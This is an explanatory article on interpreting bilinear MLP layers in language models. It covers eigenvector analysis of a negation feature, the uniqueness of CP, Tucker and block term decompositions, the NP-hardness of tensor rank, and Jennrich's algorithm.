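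Two comparisons support this reading without relying on the labels of the input features. In the plane of the two eigenvectors, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "bad" and "good" coincides with the sentiment cluster, and the MLP's input for a text containing only the word "not" coincides with the negation cluster. The eigenvectors also group features that the dictionary lists separately, such as danger, worry and bad endings. On their web page, Pearce and colleagues suggest that this partly resolves feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several features.

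### How well two eigenvectors predict the feature

The approximation from only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of not-good. On inputs where the feature is active, the correlation is 0.76, so a linear fit would account for about 58% of the variation in the feature's strength. The two eigenvectors therefore capture the main mechanism, but the other 510 still contribute substantially.

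Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It also lies within a single layer. The current token is "not", but attention must bring in the information that the story has turned dangerous from earlier tokens, and the analysis starts after that step. The researchers support the circuit with correlations and do not report removing the two eigenvectors to see whether the model stops predicting "safe".

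*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* applies such interventions to Gemma-2-27B, an ordinary model with no bilinear layers and about 800 times as many parameters as the TinyStories model. It uses a dataset of made-up words to separate logic from the meanings of familiar words. A small set of features at layer 10 responds to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and manipulating them inverts the model's logical state. Removing features in early layers weakens the later representations by about 40%. These interventions provide better causal evidence than a correlation, but they require running the model on selected inputs, whereas the interactions in the TinyStories circuit come from the weights once the features are given.

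### The test on other features

To find out whether not-good is unusual, Pearce and colleagues approximated many output features in the same way. They used the TinyStories model and two larger bilinear transformers trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The larger models have 12 and 16 layers, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, and each was trained on about 32 billion tokens. In all three models, they examined a layer roughly two thirds of the way through.

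With a single eigenvector, the average correlation between the approximation and the feature's activation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested only the TinyStories model, 69% of features were above 0.75. For nine randomly chosen features in the largest model, the two-eigenvector correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75.

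These results are better than one might expect from interaction matrices with hundreds of eigenvectors, but the correlations include only inputs on which the feature is active. In the TinyStories dictionary, 30 of 2,048 features are active at a time, so the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. The researchers exclude the other tokens, arguing that small values are mostly noise, which lowers the correlation on inactive inputs, and that large activations are the ones worth explaining.

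That is a sensible reason, but the score then doesn't count false alarms. An approximation could rank the active inputs almost perfectly and still give large values on thousands of tokens where the feature is off. A high score therefore means that a few eigenvectors predict how strong a feature is when it is active. To replace the layer's computation with two eigenvectors, one would also need to know how well they predict whether the feature is active.

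### The effect of autoencoder training time

The most surprising result in the language experiments is in an appendix. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of layer 12 of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. They measured how well two eigenvectors approximated the features, again only on active inputs.

| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
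|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Loss recovered usually means the share of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions that remains when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. The five autoencoders are similar in quality by this measure and by reconstruction error, yet the mean correlation more than triples. In the least-trained autoencoders, the features fall into two groups, one with low correlations and one with high ones, and this split disappears with longer training. The researchers describe this change as a "hidden" transition near convergence. How often a feature is active has little to do with how well the eigenvectors approximate it.

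The bilinear layer was the same in all five cases and only the output directions changed, so the simplicity of an interaction matrix depends on both the layer and the chosen direction. For example, suppose the interaction matrices for two output directions, u₁ and u₂, each have a single nonzero eigenvalue. The matrix for u₁ + u₂ is their sum and generally has two nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix for a direction that mixes fifty such outputs can have fifty, and two eigenvectors then approximate it badly. An autoencoder that has not finished training may contain many such mixtures and still reconstruct the activations well, because reconstruction only requires the directions to add up to the right vector.

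If this explanation is right, the result suggests that the autoencoder is approaching directions that function as units in the layer's computation, because longer training produces simple interaction matrices even though nothing in the training rewards them. One could then check a dictionary by counting the important eigenvalues, or search the weights for output directions with simple interaction matrices. Pearce and colleagues did not try such a search.

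This result is less encouraging for the claim that the method explains a model from its weights alone. Someone who used the first autoencoder in the table would have concluded that the layer's features are too complicated for a few eigenvectors, and the usual quality measures would not have revealed the mistake. The correlation was still rising at the last doubling, by 0.07, but even then its mean with two eigenvectors was 0.59, below the 0.65 that the main test found with one. The dictionaries here were four times as wide relative to the layer's output, which may account for some of the difference, but the main results clearly depend on how the researchers trained the autoencoders.

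### Directions from data, eigenvectors at right angles

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they need a dataset to find output directions. This weakens the argument that weights can reveal behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The interaction matrix for not-good holds for any text, including text unlike a children's story. But if the layer also computes something that never occurs in the autoencoder's training data, the dictionary is unlikely to contain a direction for it, and nobody will think to compute its interaction matrix. A singular value decomposition of the flattened tensor needs no dictionary, but the researchers demonstrated it only on MNIST.

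They also warn that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning, and expect the right angles between eigenvectors to be a problem mainly when many eigenvalues are large. The negation circuit mostly avoids this problem because it has only two large eigenvalues and depends on sentiment and negation, which the model represents in clearly different directions. Still, neither eigenvector represents sentiment or negation alone. One is roughly their sum and the other roughly their difference, and the researchers needed the input features to see this. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor, which would allow its components to overlap. A CP decomposition also does not require right angles.

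## CP and Tucker decompositions, and when they are unique

The eigenvector method needs output directions, which came from the digit labels in the classifier and from an autoencoder in the language model. Without such directions, one has to decompose the layer's tensor B as a whole. The main options are the Tucker and CP decompositions and a simpler method that first turns B into a matrix. They differ importantly in how much one can change the pieces without changing the tensor. If many sets of pieces add up to the same tensor, the set an algorithm returns may reflect the algorithm more than the layer.

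### Finding output directions with an SVD

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, each weighted by a positive singular value. The left-hand vectors are orthogonal to one another, and so are the right-hand ones. Pearce and colleagues applied SVD to their MNIST classifier by flattening B into a matrix, keeping the output index and merging the two input indices. With ten digit scores and 512 embedding coordinates, the matrix has 10 rows and 262,144 columns.

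Each term of the SVD pairs an output direction u with a row of 262,144 numbers. Reshaped into a 512 × 512 matrix, this row is u's interaction matrix divided by the singular value, and we can split it into eigenvectors as before. The singular value is the size of u's interaction matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first output direction has the largest interaction matrix of all unit-length directions, the second has the largest of those orthogonal to the first, and so on.

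For example, take a layer with the outputs y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = 3x₁² − x₂². The SVD finds the output directions (1, 1)/√2, with singular value 4.24, and (1, −1)/√2, with singular value 1.41. The first interaction matrix contains only x₁², which the outputs share, and the second contains only x₂², which distinguishes them. If y₁ and y₂ were the scores of two classes, the first term would have no effect on the decision, even though its singular value is three times as large. In a classifier, it would make sense to subtract the average interaction matrix over the classes before taking the SVD.

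In the MNIST model, the first direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits using the top half of the image, according to whether the top stroke starts or ends on the left or the right. A single digit, such as 5 or 6, dominated some directions, and the less important directions highlighted parts of digits that were hard to describe.

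Pearce and colleagues conclude that these directions are not much easier to interpret than the digits themselves. They expect the method to be more useful for models with many output classes, but also to need more computation. Like eigenvectors, the output directions must be at right angles to each other, even if the layer writes related concepts to overlapping directions.

### The Tucker decomposition

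A Tucker decomposition writes a tensor as a smaller core tensor multiplied by one matrix along each index. For B this means

B_kij = Σ_abc C_abc U_ka V_ib W_jc,

where C is the core, the columns of U are output directions, and the columns of V and W are input directions. Each entry of the core is the weight with which one pair of input directions drives one output direction. The higher-order SVD is a standard way to compute it. It flattens the tensor once for each index, takes the left-hand vectors of each SVD as the columns of U, V and W, and then contracts the tensor with all three matrices to get the core. Pearce and colleagues flattened B only along its output index. In the terminology of Tarasov and colleagues, this is a Tucker-1 decomposition, which compresses one index and leaves the other two alone.

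The factor matrices and core of a Tucker decomposition are not unique. For any invertible matrix S of the right size, replacing V with VS and multiplying the core by S⁻¹ along the same index leaves B unchanged. Requiring the columns of V to be orthonormal limits S to rotations and reflections, which still leaves infinitely many choices. The higher-order SVD picks one solution by placing further conditions on the core. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that neither the vectors in a Tucker decomposition nor the entries of its core are directly interpretable.

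The spaces that these vectors span don't depend on S, because the columns of V and VS span the same space. A Tucker decomposition can therefore show which input directions don't affect a layer's output, but it can't identify which of the remaining directions are meaningful. If a layer uses all 512 dimensions of its input and output, the core of an exact Tucker decomposition is as large as B. Tucker methods have been more useful for attention, where one index can run over the heads.

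### Why a third index can prevent rotation

A CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of outer products, with one vector per index in each term:

B_kij = Σ_r a_rk b_ri c_rj.

A tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly. Reordering the terms doesn't change the tensor, and neither does rescaling the vectors within a term so that their product stays the same, for example by doubling one and halving another. A CP decomposition is called unique if these are the only changes that preserve the tensor.

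Matrix decompositions have no such uniqueness without an added condition such as orthogonality, and even that is not always enough. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of the outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with itself. The same is true of f = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (−0.8, 0.6), and of any other pair of orthogonal unit vectors.

With a third index, we can form a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor whose first slice is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself and whose second slice is the outer product of (0, 1) with itself. These vectors cannot be replaced with f and g, because both slices would have to be weighted sums of the same two outer products. The first slice's off-diagonal entry would be 0.48 times the difference of the two weights. This entry is zero, so the weights must be equal. But equal weights give a multiple of the identity matrix, which the first slice is not.

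If two outer products can be combined to produce both slices, each must be a combination of the slices, and every such combination is diagonal. A diagonal matrix is an outer product only if it has at most one nonzero entry, so the original two terms are the only pair that works.

Chemists have long relied on the uniqueness of CP decompositions to analyze mixtures. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven, 2014) mentions its use with fluorescence measurements. Each chemical absorbs and emits light at characteristic wavelengths. Measuring several samples gives a tensor indexed by excitation wavelength, emission wavelength and sample, and each chemical contributes approximately one outer product. If the CP decomposition is unique, its terms give the spectra of the chemicals, even if nobody knew what was in the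 mixture.

### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal published the best-known condition for uniqueness in 1977. It uses a stricter version of matrix rank called the k-rank, which is the largest number k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only one such set. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2 and k-rank 2. The columns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) also have rank 2, but k-rank 1 because the first two are parallel.

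The vectors in a CP decomposition with R terms form the columns of three matrices, one per index. Kruskal proved that the decomposition is unique if the k-ranks of these matrices add up to at least 2R + 2. In the 2 × 2 × 2 example, all three k-ranks are 2, so their sum is 6, the minimum the condition requires for two terms. If the two slices were equal, the third k-rank would drop to 1 and the condition would fail. The decomposition would indeed not be unique, because the tensor would be two copies of one rank-2 matrix, which can be split into two rank-one terms in many ways.

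Kruskal's theorem applies directly to a bilinear layer, because the layer's weights are already a CP decomposition with one term per hidden unit. Each MLP layer of the TinyStories model has 512-dimensional inputs and outputs and 2,048 hidden units. Vectors with 512 entries have a k-rank of at most 512, so the three k-ranks add up to at most 1,536, but the theorem requires a sum of at least 4,098. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the decomposition may still be unique.

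At these dimensions, Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 767 hidden units, and language models usually have more hidden units than input dimensions. It could hold for the digit classifier, which has 512 hidden units and ten outputs. The k-ranks there can reach 512 + 512 + 10 = 1,034, and the condition requires 1,026. But this leaves a margin of only 8, and a few linearly dependent rows in L or R could use it up. (These applications to trained layers are direct calculations from the theorem, not published results.)

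### Uniqueness for almost all tensors

Stronger uniqueness results exist for typical tensors than for particular ones. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved one for tensors of any three dimensions. If p and q are the two smallest dimensions, each rounded down to a power of two, then tensors of rank at most pq/4 have a unique CP decomposition, except for a set of measure zero. Tensors built from randomly drawn vectors fall into this set with probability zero.

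For a 512 × 512 × 512 tensor, the bound is 512 · 512 / 4 = 65,536 terms. The layer with 2,048 hidden units is far below this. An older bound by Volker Strassen, in the extended form that Chiantini and colleagues cite, is even higher.

| Result for 512 × 512 × 512 tensors | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition can hold up to | 767 |
| Hidden units in the TinyStories layer | 2,048 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani's bound for almost all tensors | 65,536 |
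| Strassen's bound, as extended, for almost all tensors | 86,983 |
| Typical tensors have no unique decomposition above | 87,495 |

The last number comes from counting parameters. Each term has 3 · 512 − 2 = 1,534 free parameters, since rescaling the vectors within a term removes two. The tensor has about 134 million entries. With 87,496 terms, there are more free parameters than entries, so the equations generally have infinitely many solutions.

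These theorems are stated for complex numbers, but they also apply to real weights. A real decomposition that is unique over the complex numbers is also unique over the reals, because any real alternative would also be a complex one. The exceptional set is defined by polynomial equations that don't hold for all complex weights. Such equations can't hold for all real weights either, so random real weights also fall outside the set.

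Trained weights are not random, however, and a result about almost all tensors can't prove that a particular layer's decomposition is unique. For some sizes and ranks, even typical tensors have more than one decomposition. Chiantini and Ottaviani showed that a typical 4 × 4 × 4 tensor of rank 6 has exactly two. Proving uniqueness for a single tensor beyond Kruskal's range is hard. Chiantini and colleagues present their proof for a specific 5 × 5 × 5 tensor of rank 7 as an advance, because neither Kruskal's condition nor a more recent one could handle it.

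Exact uniqueness also doesn't rule out very different decompositions that fit almost as well. Suppose we multiply the second slice of the 2 × 2 × 2 example by 0.001 and replace the first slice with the identity matrix. Kruskal's condition still holds, so the exact decomposition is unique. But if we use f and g for the first slice and set the second slice to zero, the error is only 0.001. Weight decay and training noise easily cause differences of this size. A layer whose hidden units have nearly parallel vectors could therefore have a unique exact decomposition and many very different approximate ones that are almost as good.

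### An exact CP decomposition returns the hidden units

The matrices L, R and D of a bilinear layer already give an exact CP decomposition. If that decomposition is minimal and unique, any algorithm that finds an exact CP decomposition with the fewest terms will return the layer's hidden units, perhaps in a different order and with rescaled vectors. We then learn nothing from the algorithm that we couldn't have read directly from the weights. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any bilinear layer, however well it was trained.

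A chemist measures a mixture without knowing its components, but has a physical reason to think that each component contributes one outer product. For a bilinear layer, we know all the outer products but not what they mean, and no similar law makes each hidden unit correspond to one concept. Uniqueness only guarantees that no other CP decomposition of the tensor has so few terms. If training spreads a concept over fifty hidden units, the unique decomposition spreads it over the same fifty.

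The same fact is simpler to describe in terms of the network. Any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between two multiplied matrices without changing the product. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that the entrywise product in a bilinear layer fixes a basis, so the hidden units generally can't be changed this way. Their individual directions are therefore a real property of how the layer computes its output, but people may not find them meaningful.

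A minimal CP decomposition can only differ from the layer's original hidden units if the layer is redundant or the decomposition is not unique. If two hidden units agree in two of their three vectors, they merge into one, because d ⊗ l ⊗ r₁ + d ⊗ l ⊗ r₂ = d ⊗ l ⊗ (r₁ + r₂), where ⊗ is the outer product. If they agree only in l, their sum is the outer product of l and a rank-two matrix, which can be split into two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. The algorithm may then return a different pair from the original, but nothing in the tensor makes that pair better than any other.

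### What symmetrising changes

So far, B has been the tensor as the weights give it, but only its symmetric part affects the output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write the symmetrised tensor as

½ Σ_h d_h ⊗ (l_h ⊗ r_h + r_h ⊗ l_h).

Each hidden unit is now an output vector combined with a symmetric matrix, which has rank two unless l and r are parallel. The hidden unit is no longer a single CP term, and its matrix has no preferred split into two terms. For any nonzero number c,

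(l·x)(r·x) = ¼ ((cl + r/c)·x)² − ¼ ((cl − r/c)·x)².

The rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) from the first section give the product 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂². With c = 1, this equals ¼(4x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − 3x₂)². With c = 2, it equals ¼(3.5x₁ + 3.5x₂)² − ¼(0.5x₁ + 4.5x₂)². Both are exact, but the first square weights x₁ four times as much as x₂ when c = 1 and weights them equally when c = 2.

A CP decomposition of the symmetrised tensor into such squares is therefore never unique if some hidden unit needs two of them. Kruskal's condition fails, as it should, because the two squares from one hidden unit have the same output vector, so the k-rank for the output index is 1. With N terms, the other two k-ranks are at most N each, so the three sum to at most 2N + 1, which is less than the required 2N + 2.

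### Block term decompositions

Lieven De Lathauwer's block term decomposition, from 2008, fits the symmetrised tensor better. It writes a tensor as a sum of small Tucker decompositions, called blocks, each with its own core. Tarasov and colleagues explain that it includes both Tucker and CP as special cases. It is a Tucker decomposition when there is only one block, and a CP decomposition if all the cores are single numbers. In a symmetrised bilinear layer, each block has one output direction and a two-dimensional space of input directions, so its core is 1 × 2 × 2.

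Within a block, one can still choose c freely, as in any Tucker decomposition. This doesn't affect the interpretation if we treat the block as the unit, because its output vector and its matrix stay the same. However, a different set of blocks might add up to the same tensor. Tarasov and colleagues note that conditions that rule this out are known for third-order tensors, but that they place extra requirements on the factor matrices.

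In the layer with 2,048 hidden units, the hidden units have about 3.1 million free parameters and the symmetrised tensor has about 67 million independent entries, so the parameter count doesn't rule out uniqueness. But it can't prove that the blocks are unique, as the 4 × 4 × 4 exception shows.

Even if the blocks are unique, they again only return the hidden units. The matrix of a block represents the polynomial (l·x)(r·x), which factors into linear terms in only one way, up to their order and scale. We can therefore recover l and r from the block, but we can't tell which was a row of L and which a row of R. Symmetrising removes an arbitrary choice from the weights but doesn't by itself produce new features.

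### Where the eigenvectors get their uniqueness

The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are unique up to sign if all the eigenvalues are different. Interaction matrices are symmetric and can be written as weighted sums of squares in infinitely many ways, but the eigenvectors are unique because they must be perpendicular. For a single hidden unit, cl + r/c and cl − r/c are perpendicular only if c² = |r|/|l|, which determines c up to sign. In the example with l = (1, 2) and r = (3, −1), c ≈ 1.19, and the two squares are the eigenvector terms with eigenvalues 4.04 and −3.04.

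Eigenvectors depend on the choice of coordinates because orthogonality does. The product x₁x₂ has eigenvectors along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If we rescale the second input as z = 2x₂, the same function becomes x₁z/2, and its eigenvectors are along x₁ + z and x₁ − z, which are x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ in the old coordinates. An interpreter would see different features even though the function is the same. This can happen in practice because many transformers multiply each coordinate by a learned factor just before the MLP layer, and researchers can either include these factors in L and R or leave them out.

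The terms of a CP decomposition don't have this problem. Under any invertible change of coordinates, their vectors change along with the input, so each term still computes the same function. This is an advantage even if those functions are just the hidden units.

### Decompositions with more terms than hidden units

The argument about hidden units applies only to the shortest exact decomposition. Longer exact decompositions also exist, and Pearce and colleagues describe one in an appendix. They start from a set of output directions that spans the output space, decompose each direction's interaction matrix into eigenvectors, and use the pseudoinverse to avoid counting similar output directions twice. This gives a CP decomposition of the symmetrised tensor in which each term is the outer product of an output vector with two copies of an eigenvector.

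In the digit classifier, this gives up to 10 · 512 = 5,120 terms, whereas splitting each hidden unit into two squares would need at most 1,024. The longer decomposition is still easier to understand if only a few eigenvectors per digit matter, as the experiments with deleted eigenvectors suggest.

Superposition would also lead one to expect extra terms. A layer that works with more features than it has hidden units can't give each feature its own unit, and the shortest CP decomposition would hide those features. But longer decompositions are never unique, because one can split any term into two by writing its vector r as (r − s) + s for an arbitrary s. Choosing among them requires an additional preference, such as for terms with few nonzero entries or terms that are active on few inputs. The second preference would make the decomposition depend on a dataset again.

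Pearce and colleagues suggested sparse dictionary learning for B but did not try it. The survey by Tarasov and colleagues discusses three substantive works on interpretability with tensors: the bilinear MLP paper, *TensorLens*, and PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder with quadratic and cubic terms in its decoder. As the survey describes them, none of the three fits a new CP decomposition to the trained weights of a bilinear layer.

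## Why tensor rank is hard to compute, and what that means for a layer

The rank of a layer's tensor B is the smallest number of hidden units whose outer products add up to B. Gaussian elimination finds a matrix's rank quickly by subtracting multiples of rows from one another until the remaining rows are independent, then counting them. *Tensor Rank is Hard to Approximate* (Swernofsky, 2018) explains that adding a multiple of one slice of a tensor to another likewise leaves the rank unchanged. But the slices left after elimination can each have a rank above one, so counting them doesn't give the tensor's rank. Choosing the right multiples is also NP-hard.

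A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as graph colouring, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

### The hardness results

Johan Håstad's *Tensor Rank is NP-complete* (1990) proves that computing the rank of a third-order tensor is NP-hard over the rational numbers. The proof converts a logic problem called 3SAT, with n true-or-false variables and m clauses, into a tensor. Each clause lists up to three variables, any of which may be negated. A solution assigns values to the variables so that every clause has at least one true entry. The tensor has dimensions (n + 2m + 2) × 3n × (3n + m), and its rank is 4n + 2m if the problem has a solution and larger if it has none.

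The construction relies on the many ways to split a rank-two matrix into outer products. Each variable has a slice that contains the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the rest of the tensor leaves only two useful ways to split that matrix. The split that represents "true" is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) plus a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The split that represents "false" is a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) plus a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). The slice for a clause needs only two more terms if one of these choices makes the clause true. With three variables and two clauses, the tensor is 9 × 9 × 11, and solving the puzzle means deciding whether its rank is 16.

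Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, point out that Håstad's argument also works for real and complex numbers. They prove that several other tensor problems are NP-hard, and each corresponds to a natural question about a bilinear layer without biases.

| NP-hard problem | The corresponding question about a layer |
|---|---|
| Tensor rank | How few hidden units reproduce the tensor? |
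| Eigenvalue | Is there a nonzero input x for which the output is λx? |
| Spectral norm | How long can the output be for an input of length one? |
| Best rank-one approximation | Which single outer product is closest to the tensor? |

The eigenvalue problem is hard even for λ = 0, where the task is to decide whether some nonzero input gives an output of zero. Hillar and Lim show this using graph colouring, in which points joined by an edge must have different colours. They encode a graph with four points and five edges as 35 quadratic polynomials in 35 unknowns. A bilinear layer with 35 inputs and 35 outputs could compute these polynomials, and the nonzero inputs it maps to zero would correspond to the graph's six valid colourings with three colours.

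The spectral norm matters for proving bounds on a layer's output, which Pearce and colleagues suggested as a use of weight-based methods. For the symmetrised tensor, it equals the greatest output length over all inputs of length one. The largest singular value of the flattened tensor is an upper bound on this norm, but it can be far too high. If a layer has 512 inputs and the single output x₁² + … + x₅₁₂², every input of length one gives an output of 1, so the spectral norm is 1, while the largest singular value is √512, or about 22.6.

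The best rank-one approximation is hard to compute for the same reason. For a symmetrised layer tensor, it combines the unit input that produces the longest output with the direction of that output, so finding it also gives the spectral norm. Hillar and Lim conclude that CP and Tucker models are NP-hard to fit even with one term. The problem remains NP-hard for tensors that are symmetric in all three indices. These are special cases of symmetrised layer tensors, so the problem is NP-hard for layers too.

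Hillar and Lim conjectured that it is also NP-hard to find the smallest number of terms needed to write a symmetric tensor as a sum of vectors each multiplied with themselves. Shitov proved this in *How Hard Is the Tensor Rank?* (2016). Schaefer and Štefankovič showed in *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) that finding the rank over a field is exactly as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations have a solution in that field. They note that the problem may be significantly easier over the complex numbers than over the real numbers.

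### Approximate ranks and an unsolved example

Even approximating the rank, which would often be enough, is hard. *Relative Error Tensor Low Rank Approximation* (Song, Woodruff and Zhong, 2017) proves that no fast method can approximate the rank to within some constant factor, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3SAT takes exponential time). Swernofsky made only the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, and ruled out fast approximation to within any factor below 1 + 1/1852.

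For a tensor of rank 2,048, that factor corresponds to an error of about one hidden unit. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that is always accurate to within 1%, but Swernofsky describes finding any nontrivial approximation algorithm as an open problem.

The exact rank of even a small tensor can be unknown, as it is for the tensor that describes multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices. The two matrices and their product have nine entries each, so the tensor is 9 × 9 × 9. Its rank is the number of hidden units that a bilinear layer needs to compute the product if L reads only the first matrix and R only the second. The usual method takes 27 multiplications. Julian Laderman reduced this to 23 in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. Swernofsky still gave the range as 19 to 23 in 2018. The tensor of the TinyStories layer has about 184,000 times as many entries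 as this one.

### When no best approximation exists

A matrix has a best approximation for every number of terms, but a tensor may not have one at all. De Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* (2008), analyze a small example that we can write as a layer with the outputs y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁². If e = (1, 0) and f = (0, 1), its symmetrised tensor is

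T = e ⊗ e ⊗ f + e ⊗ f ⊗ e + f ⊗ e ⊗ e.

This tensor has rank three. However, for any number n, the tensor

Tₙ = n (e + f/n) ⊗ (e + f/n) ⊗ (e + f/n) − n e ⊗ e ⊗ e

has only two terms. When we multiply it out, the two copies of n e ⊗ e ⊗ e cancel, and the products with a single f add up to T. All the other products contain a factor of 1/n or 1/n², so Tₙ gets as close to T as we like. It never reaches T, because T has rank three. Whatever two-term approximation we pick, a better one exists.

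The first output shows what happens to the terms. Tₙ replaces 2x₁x₂ with

n(x₁ + x₂/n)² − nx₁² = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n,

which is the standard way to estimate a derivative from two nearby points. At n = 1,000 and the input (1, 1), the two terms are 1,002.001 and −1,000, and their sum is 2.001 instead of 2. As n grows, the terms become larger and the two directions more alike, and the approximation depends more and more on their cancellation. De Silva and Lim prove that this always happens when tensors of low rank converge to one of higher rank: at least two of the terms grow without bound.

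A decomposition with almost no error can consist of two enormous, nearly identical features with opposite signs. Neither feature on its own describes anything the layer does, so the decomposition is worse for interpreting the layer than a poor fit would be.

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily well, so T has rank three and border rank two. According to *Variety Membership Testing, Algebraic Natural Proofs, and Geometric Complexity Theory* (2019), nobody had yet determined whether border rank is also NP-hard to compute.

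Two hidden units, x₁ · x₂ and x₁ · x₁, can compute the example layer exactly. Symmetrising raises the rank because it turns x₁x₂ into a matrix of rank two. A researcher who symmetrises a layer before fitting a CP decomposition may therefore run into this problem even though the original weights don't have it.

De Silva and Lim show that tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a positive volume in every space of third-order tensors whose dimensions are all at least two, so a tensor with random entries has a nonzero chance of being one of them. Among real 2 × 2 × 2 tensors, every tensor of rank three lacks a best two-term approximation.

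### Real and complex rank

Allowing complex numbers in a decomposition can lower the rank of a real tensor, although it never changes the rank of a real matrix. For example, a layer with outputs y₁ = x₁² − x₂² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂ computes the real and imaginary parts of z², where z = x₁ + ix₂. With complex numbers, it needs only two squares, z² and z̄², where z̄ = x₁ − ix₂: y₁ = (z² + z̄²)/2 and y₂ = (z² − z̄²)/(2i). With real numbers, the symmetrised tensor has rank three. The squares x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)² are enough, because y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂².

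Hillar and Lim give a similar example for rational numbers. Their 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has integer entries and is a sum of two rank-one terms if the vectors may contain √2, but it needs more than two if the vectors must be rational.

Almost all complex 2 × 2 × 2 tensors have rank two, but real ones have no single typical rank. Göran Bergqvist calculated in 2013 that a real tensor whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution has rank two with probability π/4, or about 79%, and rank three otherwise. The rank-three tensors, about one in five, have no best two-term approximation.

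### What a trained layer gives us in advance

Computing tensor rank is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every tensor, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. This is a worst-case result, and the rank of a particular tensor may still be easy to compute. The tensors in Håstad's proof encode logic puzzles in carefully placed zeros and ones, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce anything similar.

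A trained layer also comes with an exact decomposition whose size is the layer's hidden width, so that width is an upper bound on the tensor's rank. The matrix rank of any flattening of the tensor is a lower bound. The two bounds can meet for the digit classifier, which has 512 hidden units. If L and R are invertible 512 × 512 matrices and every hidden unit affects some output, flattening the tensor along an input index gives a matrix of rank 512. The tensor's rank is then exactly 512, and standard matrix routines are enough to prove it.

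The TinyStories layer has rank at most 2,048, its hidden width. If the layer uses all of its dimensions, the flattenings give a lower bound of only 512. With random weights, the rank would almost certainly be 2,048, by the uniqueness theorems for typical tensors.

Someone interpreting a layer rarely needs its exact rank, because the shortest exact decomposition usually just returns the hidden units. The hardness results matter more for finding new decompositions, such as a short approximation or a longer decomposition with simpler terms. No general method can guarantee finding the best one, so the result depends on the algorithm and its assumptions.

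### Jennrich's algorithm

Under the right assumptions, a CP decomposition is easy to compute. The classic method is simultaneous diagonalisation, or Jennrich's algorithm. Consider a layer with two hidden units, x₁ · x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) · x₂. The rows of L are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rows of R are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first output adds the hidden units with weights 1 and 1, and the second with weights 3 and 1. The two slices of the tensor, before symmetrising, are

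- S₁, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1)
- S₂, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 1).

Suppose we know only these slices. Multiplying S₂ by the inverse of S₁ gives the matrix with rows (3, −2) and (0, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. The eigenvectors are the rows of L, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a hidden unit's weights in the two outputs.

This works because the slices can be written as S₁ = LᵀD₁R and S₂ = LᵀD₂R, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of output weights. R cancels in the product S₂S₁⁻¹, leaving Lᵀ(D₂D₁⁻¹)(Lᵀ)⁻¹. This is an eigendecomposition with the rows of L as eigenvectors. The same steps with transposed slices give the rows of R, and a row of L and a row of R belong together if they have the same eigenvalue. Solving linear equations then gives the output weights. The same method works for a tensor with more than two slices, with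 two random weighted sums of the slices in place of S₁ and S₂.

The algorithm can recover vectors that are not at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it avoids the main limitation of the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix. It runs in polynomial time. However, the rows of L must be linearly independent, and so must the rows of R, so the layer can't have more hidden units than input dimensions. The weight ratios must also all be different. If two are nearly equal, small errors in the tensor can change the eigenvectors a lot.

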